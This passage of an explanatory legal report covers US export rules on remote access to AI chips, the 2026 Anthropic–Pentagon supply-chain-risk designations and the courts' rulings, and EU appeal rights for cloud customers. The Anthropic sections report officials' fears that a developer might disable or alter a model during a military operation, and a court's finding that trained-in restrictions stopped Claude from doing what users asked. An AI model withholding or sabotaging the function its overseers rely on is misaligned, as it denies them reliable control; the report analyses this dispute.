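- the shareholders' agreement, to show that the Hong Kong firm kept no veto and no right to buy back its stake;
- audited accounts, to show that no other company treats the developer as its subsidiary;
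- board minutes, leases and staff records, to show that its headquarters are in Singapore.

The founders' nationality matters less. Someone born in Shanghai can own a Singapore company that has no Chinese parent. If an operator refuses a developer just because its founders have Chinese names or nationality, it is applying a test that isn't in the rule.

### Who can ask the US government

BIS expects the license application to come from the exporter or re-exporter, or from the owner or operator of the data center, because they control the chips. A developer that only runs programs on the chips has nothing to export or transfer, so it can't solve the problem by applying itself. It can ask the operator to apply and can supply the documents, but it can't make the operator apply.

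Applying for a license could help, even though the developer argues that none is needed. BIS normally returns an application without a decision if the transaction does not need a license, and the operator could show that response to its bank and chip supplier. But BIS would be relying on the facts in the application, so the response would protect the operator only if those facts were true.

Another option is an advisory opinion from BIS, which answers written questions about how its regulations apply and aims to do so within 30 days. The regulations don't clearly limit these requests to exporters, so the developer could probably ask for an opinion itself, although a joint request with the operator would be more useful. An opinion suits a dispute about what the rule means, such as whether an investor with 30 percent of the shares and a veto over the budget counts as a parent. It is less suited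 to a dispute about whether the 2025 sale was genuine, because BIS would rely on the facts it was given and would not usually investigate them.

BIS may also find some questions hard to answer because other officials wrote the rule. BIS credited the text to the National Security Council, which advises the President, and the Treasury Department. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

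The developer has little prospect of a formal appeal. BIS's summary of the rule lists duties for data centers, chip factories and exporters, but no procedure for their customers. Under the general export regulations, a person directly harmed by a BIS action can appeal to a senior Commerce official, but a Malaysian operator's refusal to serve the developer is not a BIS action. If the operator applied for a license and BIS denied it, the developer could try to argue that the denial harmed it directly, but without an application there is no BIS decision to appeal.

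Going to court looks no easier. The developer has no US office, so it may have no constitutional rights, and the export act exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary court review. An argument based on *Jackson*, that the US government had ordered the refusal, would be weak because the operator judged for itself who owned the developer. The developer's best legal claim is probably against the operator for breach of contract, but that depends on terms the operator most likely wrote.

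### Whether another provider would decide differently

Instead of ending the account, the operator could cut the developer from 800 chips to 750. If the operator has no other customers in the category, this would keep it below the threshold even if the database were right. The developer would lose about 6 percent of its computing power while it gathered its documents. A developer in the middle of a training run may have to restart from a checkpoint to use fewer chips, but that is far better than losing all of them.

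Another provider might well accept the developer. It may use a better database, or have staff who read company documents instead of relying on a risk score. It might also have no Chinese-owned customers and so be further below the threshold. But if both providers buy their ownership data from the same company, the second will find the same outdated entry. The developer should also ask the database company for a correction, which could help it with every provider that uses the data.

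A provider's nationality may also affect its decision. Under another part of the rule, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly, but they still have to check their customers under section 744.24. A local operator that wants more chips needs BIS's approval even if it has no Chinese customers, so it has a stronger reason to avoid any customer that might raise questions.

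BIS has also warned that it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Losing access to new chips could end an operator's business, which is far worse than losing one customer's revenue. Operators therefore have an even stronger incentive to over-comply than Microsoft had when the EU sanctioned Nayara.

The developer could also split its work between two unconnected data centers, with 400 chips each. Both operators would be below the threshold, whatever they believed about the developer's owners. But a suspicious operator would probably see this as the "structuring" that know-your-customer checks are supposed to catch, so the developer should tell both operators what it is doing and why. A training run that needs 800 closely connected chips would also be much slower across two sites, or would not work at all.

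The developer could instead rent chips located in the United States, which the rule doesn't appear to cover. An American provider makes its own checks, though, and can refuse the developer under its standard terms. Congress has considered closing this route. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as extending BIS's powers to foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that the bill is meant to cover computing power hosted in the United States and would require more checks on customers' identities.

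### A rule about a category and a listing by name

BIS used both methods within a week. On November 23, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, it added seven Southeast Asian companies and organizations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Anyone can look up Megaspeed on that list, but the Singapore developer is on no list, and perhaps only one operator in Malaysia has doubts about the developer.

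This privacy is valuable because a developer that one data center refuses under the November rule can still deal normally with everyone else, as long as the suspicion does not spread. A listed company, by contrast, can lose banks, suppliers and customers that had no legal duty to drop it.

The suspicion about the Singapore developer is also easier to disprove than BIS's vague accusation against Zhipu, because it concerns ownership, which a few documents can largely establish. A fair reviewer could correct the mistake in days, while companies such as Hefei Bitland have waited years to get off the Entity List.

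However, nobody has to look at the documents. A listed company can petition the End-User Review Committee, which must eventually vote and answer in writing. The Singapore developer can write to its provider, but the rule doesn't require the provider to reply, explain its decision or have someone else check it. Even if the Malaysian operator admits and corrects its mistake, an operator in Thailand can still make the same one the next month.

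The November rule treats developers that do have a Chinese parent alike, whatever work they do, so a company that makes software for hospitals is in the same category as one that designs missiles. Zhipu, by contrast, could in principle win removal from the Entity List by showing that it does no military work. Under the November rule, a developer's conduct can matter only when BIS reviews a license application, which a provider must be willing to file. The 90-day deadline makes this less likely, because a provider can be certain of complying in time if it drops the customer, but not if it applies for a license.

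A category appeals to the government mainly because companies can't escape it by changing their names or setting up subsidiaries. Officials also don't have to investigate each company first, which can be slow. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and held up the company's listing for months. A category applies to every company in it on the same day, so nobody can lobby to delay it for just one.

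Mistakes under a category rule are also harder for outsiders to count. BIS publishes each listing in the Federal Register, and it could publish the number of license applications from data centers. But when an operator turns a customer away without applying for a license, BIS may never learn of it. A low number of license refusals could mean that BIS was generous, or that operators had already turned away the doubtful customers.

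### The government's case and the objections

BIS calls the rule a logical extension of older controls. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States. The same company could still use those chips by renting them from a data center in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology calls renting chips over the internet a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import them.

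The government mainly fears what Chinese developers could do with enough computing power. BIS lists better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation, though it doesn't claim that every customer in the category is working on these. It argues that an army or an intelligence agency can later use a model trained for ordinary business, and that nobody can undo the training. This is a serious argument for controlling large training runs by companies that the Chinese government can pressure, but not for refusing a company that no one in China owns or controls. The government therefore loses nothing if operators correct the mistake of refusing such a company.

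Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls on remote access and smuggling, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would raise America's computing power in 2027 from six times what Chinese companies have to twelve times. By 2030 it would be five to seventeen times as much, depending mostly on how many chips China could make itself. These estimates are for all the measures together, so they don't show how much the November rule would achieve alone. Rhodium Group also thinks that even a friendlier policy toward China would first need to close off smuggling and unregulated remote access, since the United States has little to bargain with if Chinese companies can get the chips anyway.

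Critics in the technology industry, including Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, argue that tighter controls encourage China to build its own chips instead of continuing to rely on American ones. The two sides disagree partly about timing. People who expect AI to be building its own successors within months think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power and could lose that lead if it delays tightening controls. If progress is more gradual, China has longer to catch up, and the lost sales matter more.

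The rule has already disrupted business well beyond the companies it is aimed at. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had put related loans on hold. Much of this probably comes from the new license requirement for shipments to those countries, not from the rule on data centers' customers. Still, a developer with no link to China can lose its place in a new data center if the data center's chips never arrive.

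BIS issued the rule as "interim final", so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS can then change the threshold, explain how to add customers together or give customers a way to prove who owns them. The deadline for existing services comes 29 days later. Unless BIS acts unusually fast, operators will have to decide about their doubtful customers before they know whether the rule will change.

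## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a designation tested in two courts

The US government can also pressure a developer through its suppliers. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from continuing to rent computing power to Anthropic, because all three do business with the military.

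The underlying dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models. After his announcement, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" twice, each time under a different law. In August a federal judge in San Francisco threw out one designation, partly because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

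### The dispute over Claude

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes a relationship between Anthropic and the US government that had gone well until early 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

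In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

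Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that he might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable.

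Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later and called the decision final.

### What the boycott meant for Amazon, Google and Microsoft

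Hegseth's post barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Renting out chips is a commercial activity, so each cloud provider would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The post also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, which it would have struggled to do if its largest compute suppliers had complied with the ban.

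The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the boycott. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. But they refused to agree to an injunction against it, and six months later Hegseth had not withdrawn it.

Lin read the post literally and wrote that any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon before she blocked the order on March 26 had violated it. She also noted that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott quietly by not giving offending companies new contracts. A cloud provider denied a contract this way would find it hard to prove why.

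The formal designations were much narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, military contractors could still use Claude for other work. The designation Lin reviewed would not have stopped them from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system. The designations applied even less directly to companies that sell compute to Anthropic, because Anthropic is their customer and does no work for them under a military contract. So without the boycott, neither designation gave Amazon, Google or Microsoft a legal reason to cut Anthropic off.

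Law firms still warned military contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's order does not mention any cloud provider ending its supply of compute.

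A smaller developer might have lost its access to cloud computing. Amazon and Google had good reason to wait for the courts, because Anthropic spends enormous sums on computing power and both companies are major investors in it. A provider weighing a start-up's $15,360 a day against its own military contracts would have much less reason to wait. Amazon's standard terms let it act on a government request alone, so the start-up could lose its account because of an order that the government's lawyers later declined to defend.

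A developer cut off by such an order could at least sue the government. Unlike the state in *Jackson*, the electricity case, Hegseth ordered companies to stop dealing with a specific customer, Anthropic.

### Two laws and two letters

Hegseth formalized both designations on March 3. Anthropic received letters about them the next day, and on March 9 it challenged each in a different court.

He made one designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed the original version in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The other designation rests on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2018 law is worded more broadly, as the D.C. Circuit sets out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

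| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation of a product |
| Effect | Excludes the supplier from work on the Pentagon's national security systems | Bars contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
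| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Less intrusive measures | A written finding that none is reasonably available, with an explanation to Congress | A written finding that none is reasonably available |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

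The Pentagon based the section 3252 designation on a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said reorganizations had moved the job to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

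Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it had sued. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic received the section 4713 determination on March 19, more than two weeks after it took effect.

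### Why Judge Lin found a due process violation

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the President's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. She issued her final ruling on August 27, after the government produced its records. Her due process analysis uses the Mathews test, but Anthropic first had to show that the government had taken away something the Fifth Amendment protects.

Damage to a company's reputation is not enough for that. Under US courts' "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government must also have taken away a legal right or status. The classic example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law under which officials publicly posted the names of people who drank too much (the stigma) and shops could not sell them alcohol (the "plus").

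The stigma came from the government labeling Anthropic an adversary and a danger to national security. The "plus" was that Anthropic lost the right to be considered for federal work or to work with military contractors. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on its public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain contracts.

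The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because by then her injunction was protecting the company.

This part of the ruling could help other American developers, because a developer can have a protected interest without an existing government contract or any property in the usual sense. It would probably have one if officials publicly named it as a risk and ordered cloud providers to refuse it. If a provider suspends a developer quietly and on its own judgment, the government has not stigmatized the developer, and there is no government defendant to sue.

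Lin thought the risk of error was serious because Michael's memo was based on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic replaces a model by training a new one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.

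Anthropic could have explained this in a short letter. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael repeated the central technical claim, that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had been able to answer, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risks of updated models. But the Pentagon kept the designation, so an earlier answer might have corrected its reasons without changing its decision.

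The government had to show why it could not wait. The Ninth Circuit had accepted in *Al Haramain* that a warning might let a suspected terrorist group move its money. Lin found no comparable risk with Anthropic. The Pentagon had tested the models it was using and controlled when it would deploy any future ones, so Anthropic could not suddenly introduce a dangerous version. The government also did not show that it had to keep its reasons secret, and it later filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

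The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin answered that later review can replace an earlier hearing only when there is a strong reason to act first. Hegseth's ultimatum did not count as a hearing. In it, he told Anthropic what he would do if it refused his terms, but not that the Pentagon suspected it of being able to sabotage military software.

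Lin accepted that a real emergency could justify making a section 3252 designation without advance notice, and that many foreign adversaries have no due process rights. But Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business, and she saw no emergency.

### Lin's other findings and her remedy

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on free speech, concluding that the government had retaliated against it for criticizing the Pentagon in public. Officials had repeatedly cited the company's rhetoric and dealings with the press, and had mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

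She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns adversaries that might secretly subvert a system, because Anthropic was a supplier openly refusing a contract term. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but she found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could have used its ordinary procurement powers to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help.

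Anthropic lost its argument that the President had violated the separation of powers, along with some claims against particular agencies. But it obtained a stronger remedy than the Iranian group had won from the D.C. Circuit in 2001, or Hesai in 2026. In both cases, the court found procedural errors but left the designation in force while the government reconsidered. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation because the Pentagon had violated the law's substantive requirements as well as its procedural ones. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

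### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the section 4713 designation 2-1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk under the 2018 law. He noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

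Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the majority's reasoning. The law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law requires no bad motive. In its view, Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not rule out the risk, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber" that never change.

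Lin showed that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. The majority had a different concern, that the military will need new models and Anthropic decides how those behave. Testing would reduce this risk but perhaps not remove it, since a test cannot cover every situation in which a model will be used in a war.

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had claimed urgency as an excuse to skip the advance notice the 2018 law requires. The majority said any error was harmless because Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider.

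This reasoning makes it hard for any supplier to complain about missing notice. If a failed response after the event proves that an earlier one would have been useless, an agency can skip the warning, reject the response and cite the rejection. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February, which makes changing course harder than it is for someone still deciding. He also refused reconsideration 15 days after the judges had heard oral argument. Still, the majority had a practical point, because Anthropic had not changed its contract terms and the Pentagon by then knew Anthropic's position well.

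The majority rejected the constitutional due process claim for a related reason. It held that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, so it could hear from Anthropic after excluding it instead of before. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic notice and reasons, then a fair opportunity to respond.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

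Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, which do not include a supplier openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition.

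Her position was no surprise after the argument in May. Law & Crime reported that she had asked Anthropic's lawyer there whether there was any evidence the company was a bad actor, and that he said there was none.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review actions under section 4713, so Lin could not rule on that designation, and section 3252 was not at issue in the D.C. Circuit. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about section 3252, the narrower law. If manipulation needs no ill will, a company that openly restricts its product can be "any person" who might manipulate it under section 4713 without being an adversary who might subvert it under section 3252.

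The orders are therefore compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling bars the Pentagon from enforcing the boycott and the agencies she ruled against from carrying out the President's ban. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can keep selling compute to Anthropic.

The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both accept that an emergency can justify holding a hearing after the decision, but the D.C. Circuit saw an emergency in the first week of March and Lin did not. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that he was responding to a contract dispute. The courts had somewhat different records, but both were judging the actions of the same officials over the same few days.

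The two courts even read one incident differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any designation, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

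### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that an army has to know before a battle whether its software will work. An AI model is partly opaque even to its maker, and a supplier that reserves the right to forbid some lawful uses adds to the uncertainty. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he complained that Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. He conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

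The government can also argue that refusing to buy Claude directly would not have been enough, because contractors build it into products they sell to the military. Checking every use would have taken time, and the D.C. Circuit thought Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead. Judges are also poorly equipped to review his decisions during a war. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a conflict.

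Anthropic's best argument is that all of this justifies changing suppliers but not calling Anthropic a security threat. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and praised the product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help with the transition. The officials who called the company a grave danger were still negotiating with it on March 4. Later in the spring, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model.

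A designation also worries other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, so its members have an interest in a narrow reading. The worry is still reasonable, because every AI company trains restrictions into its models and the majority's test depends on what a company does to its product, regardless of its reasons.

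The government's strongest argument seems to be that it is free to choose what it buys, and its weakest that it needed to skip notice. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. An agency that can keep using a product for six months can usually take a week to hear from the company that makes it. The Pentagon could have paused new installations during that week if it worried that contractors would keep building Claude into new systems.

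### The appeals and the time they have taken

Anthropic got temporary relief quickly and final answers slowly. The table counts from the formal designations on March 3.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after designation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the section 4713 determination | March 19 | 16 |
| Lin temporarily blocks the boycott and the section 3252 designation | March 26 | 23 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | April 8 | 36 |
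| Hegseth refuses to reconsider | June 3 | 92 |
| Lin's final ruling | August 27 | 177 |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling | September 25 | 206 |

Both courts moved quickly for cases like this. The D.C. Circuit had agreed to hear the case on an expedited schedule, whereas companies such as Hefei Bitland have spent years on the Entity List. But 23 days would be a long time without compute. The start-up in the earlier example had 12 days of training left when its provider suspended it, so even Lin's first order would have come too late to save its run. Anthropic could also afford to fight in two courts at once, and former judges, retired officers and employees of its competitors filed briefs supporting it.

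Both cases may continue. The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's earlier decisions and Lin's order. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to narrower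 threats.

The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The section 4713 designation remains in force in the meantime.

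### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a separate US government order suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, reportedly after a warning from Amazon. Unlike the designations, which limited what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy, the order limited whom Anthropic could serve. Neither court's ruling on supply chain risk decides how much notice such an order requires.

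Amazon's reported role connects the order to cloud computing. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and sells its own customers access to Claude. A provider in that position can learn a lot about a developer's models, and it can take a concern to officials without suspending anyone's account. If officials act on the warning, the developer needs to know both what the provider told them and what the officials decided. Otherwise it cannot correct a mistake in the warning, much as Anthropic could not correct Michael's memo before Hegseth acted on it.

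An American developer could bring a due process claim against such an order. That claim would matter more if the order rested on export-control law, where ordinary court review is unavailable. Foreign customers who lost access would be in a weaker position. Many would have no constitutional claim, and if they sued Anthropic or a cloud provider for breach of contract, the company would answer that the government had left it no choice.

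## Appeal rights imposed on private firms, and proposals for cloud computing

Anthropic could bring due process claims because it was challenging government decisions. A developer has no such claim against a private cloud provider, but a legislature can give developers similar rights. The European Union has given such rights to users whose accounts are closed by online companies, Britain to bank customers, and the United States to applicants rejected by lenders. Only the European law covers cloud providers.

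### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates companies that carry or store other people's information, and it imposes more duties on some than on others. A hosting service stores information at a customer's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public, as a social network does.

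Article 17 applies to all hosting services. A service that removes a customer's content, stops payments, or suspends or terminates an account must send the customer a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction takes effect. The statement must include:

- the facts behind the decision;
- any use of automated tools;
- the law or contract term the customer is supposed to have broken, and how;
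- the ways to challenge the decision.

The statement must also be precise enough for the customer to contest the decision effectively. A hosting service does not have to provide one for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which is mostly spam, or when it has no electronic contact details for the customer.

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms, and not to small ones. Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the responses, so software cannot decide alone. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

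In *Fair Moderation Process*, the legal scholar Husovec (2024) describes the outside bodies as a source of second opinions that platforms can't easily ignore. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing if they acted in good faith. Before the act existed, Husovec and Lenka Fiala had tested in experiments the idea that charging a platform a little money for every mistake gives it a reason to make fewer. Standard cloud contracts give providers little such incentive, since a provider pays almost nothing for a wrongful suspension.

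### Which parts reach a compute account

The act's preamble gives cloud computing as an example of a hosting service. It adds that a cloud service does not itself spread information to the public when it only supplies the infrastructure for someone else's website or app. An ordinary compute provider therefore has duties under Article 17 but not under Articles 20 and 21. The same is true of American providers when they serve customers in the EU.

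However, Article 17 requires a provider to give reasons only if it acted because "information provided by the recipient" was illegal or broke its terms. Malware stored on a rented server clearly qualifies. Misusing the chips, for example to mine cryptocurrency, is less clear because it is something the customer does rather than information the customer provides. Husovec argues that the act's rules on moderation should cover behavior as well as content, and on that reading a provider would probably have to give reasons when it acts on suspected misuse.

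Ownership is harder to fit within the wording, because who controls a start-up is a fact about the company, not about anything it has stored. A lawyer could argue that a false answer on an ownership form is information the customer provided, but a court might well think that stretches the wording too far.

| Why the provider closed the account | Reasons under Article 17 | Appeal under Articles 20 and 21 |
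|---|---|---|
| Stored files or code broke its terms | Yes | No |
| Suspected misuse of the chips | Probably | No |
| Suspected foreign ownership | Doubtful | No |
| Unpaid bill | No | No |

The start-up flagged for its founder's login, its new investor and its jump in computing use might therefore learn that its computing use raised concern but not that its investor did, even though the concern about the investor is the one it could most easily clear up.

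If an authority in an EU country issues an order that meets the act's requirements, the provider passes on the authority's explanation instead of writing its own. Husovec notes that authorities outside the EU cannot use this procedure. If an American agency asked a provider to close a European customer's account because of what the customer stored, the provider would still have to explain the decision to the customer.

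A customer who gets no reasons can complain to a national regulator and seek compensation. But the breach would be the missing explanation, not the suspension, so the customer would have to show a loss caused by the missing explanation, such as the extra days it spent guessing which documents to send.

A developer has stronger rights on a site where people publish AI models for anyone to download. Such a site spreads information to the public, so a developer banned over a model can use both appeals if the site is large enough.

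### How often users win

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems from the start of the act until early 2026, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These rates combine removed posts with closed accounts and cover only appealed decisions, so without a random audit they can't show how often platforms are wrong.

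Figures for suspended accounts are more relevant to a cloud customer, and much less encouraging. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, began accepting these disputes in mid-2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests by March 2026, over 5,000 of them within its remit. The centre decided fewer than 150 of those after looking at the evidence.

The platforms had not sent the evidence for the others. Some said they could not find the content that led to the suspension, and some sent only the short biography from the user's profile. If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide in the user's favour by default. The platform can ignore that decision, so the account may stay closed. The Appeals Centre still does not get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

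The Appeals Centre overturned 35 percent of the suspensions for which platforms sent evidence, compared with 59 percent for all types of dispute. The rate may be lower because platforms take more care before they close an account. Platforms may also have sent evidence mainly when it was strong, which would make 35 percent too low an estimate for suspensions in general.

Decisions took 65 days on average across all disputes. Even the 30-day wait for evidence would be longer than the 12 days of training the hypothetical start-up had left. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also identify platforms' participation and information-sharing as limits on the system. An outside appeal for cloud customers would have the same weakness unless the reviewer could demand the provider's file and impose a penalty for failing to supply it.

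### Closing a bank account in Britain

A bank account is like a cloud account in that a business can hardly operate without one, and the provider may close it over a suspicion. British banks could long close accounts without explaining why. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures*, guidance for banks that appears to predate the latest rules, described explaining a closure as helpful but not compulsory. The ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received around 4,000 complaints about closed or refused accounts in one financial year, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

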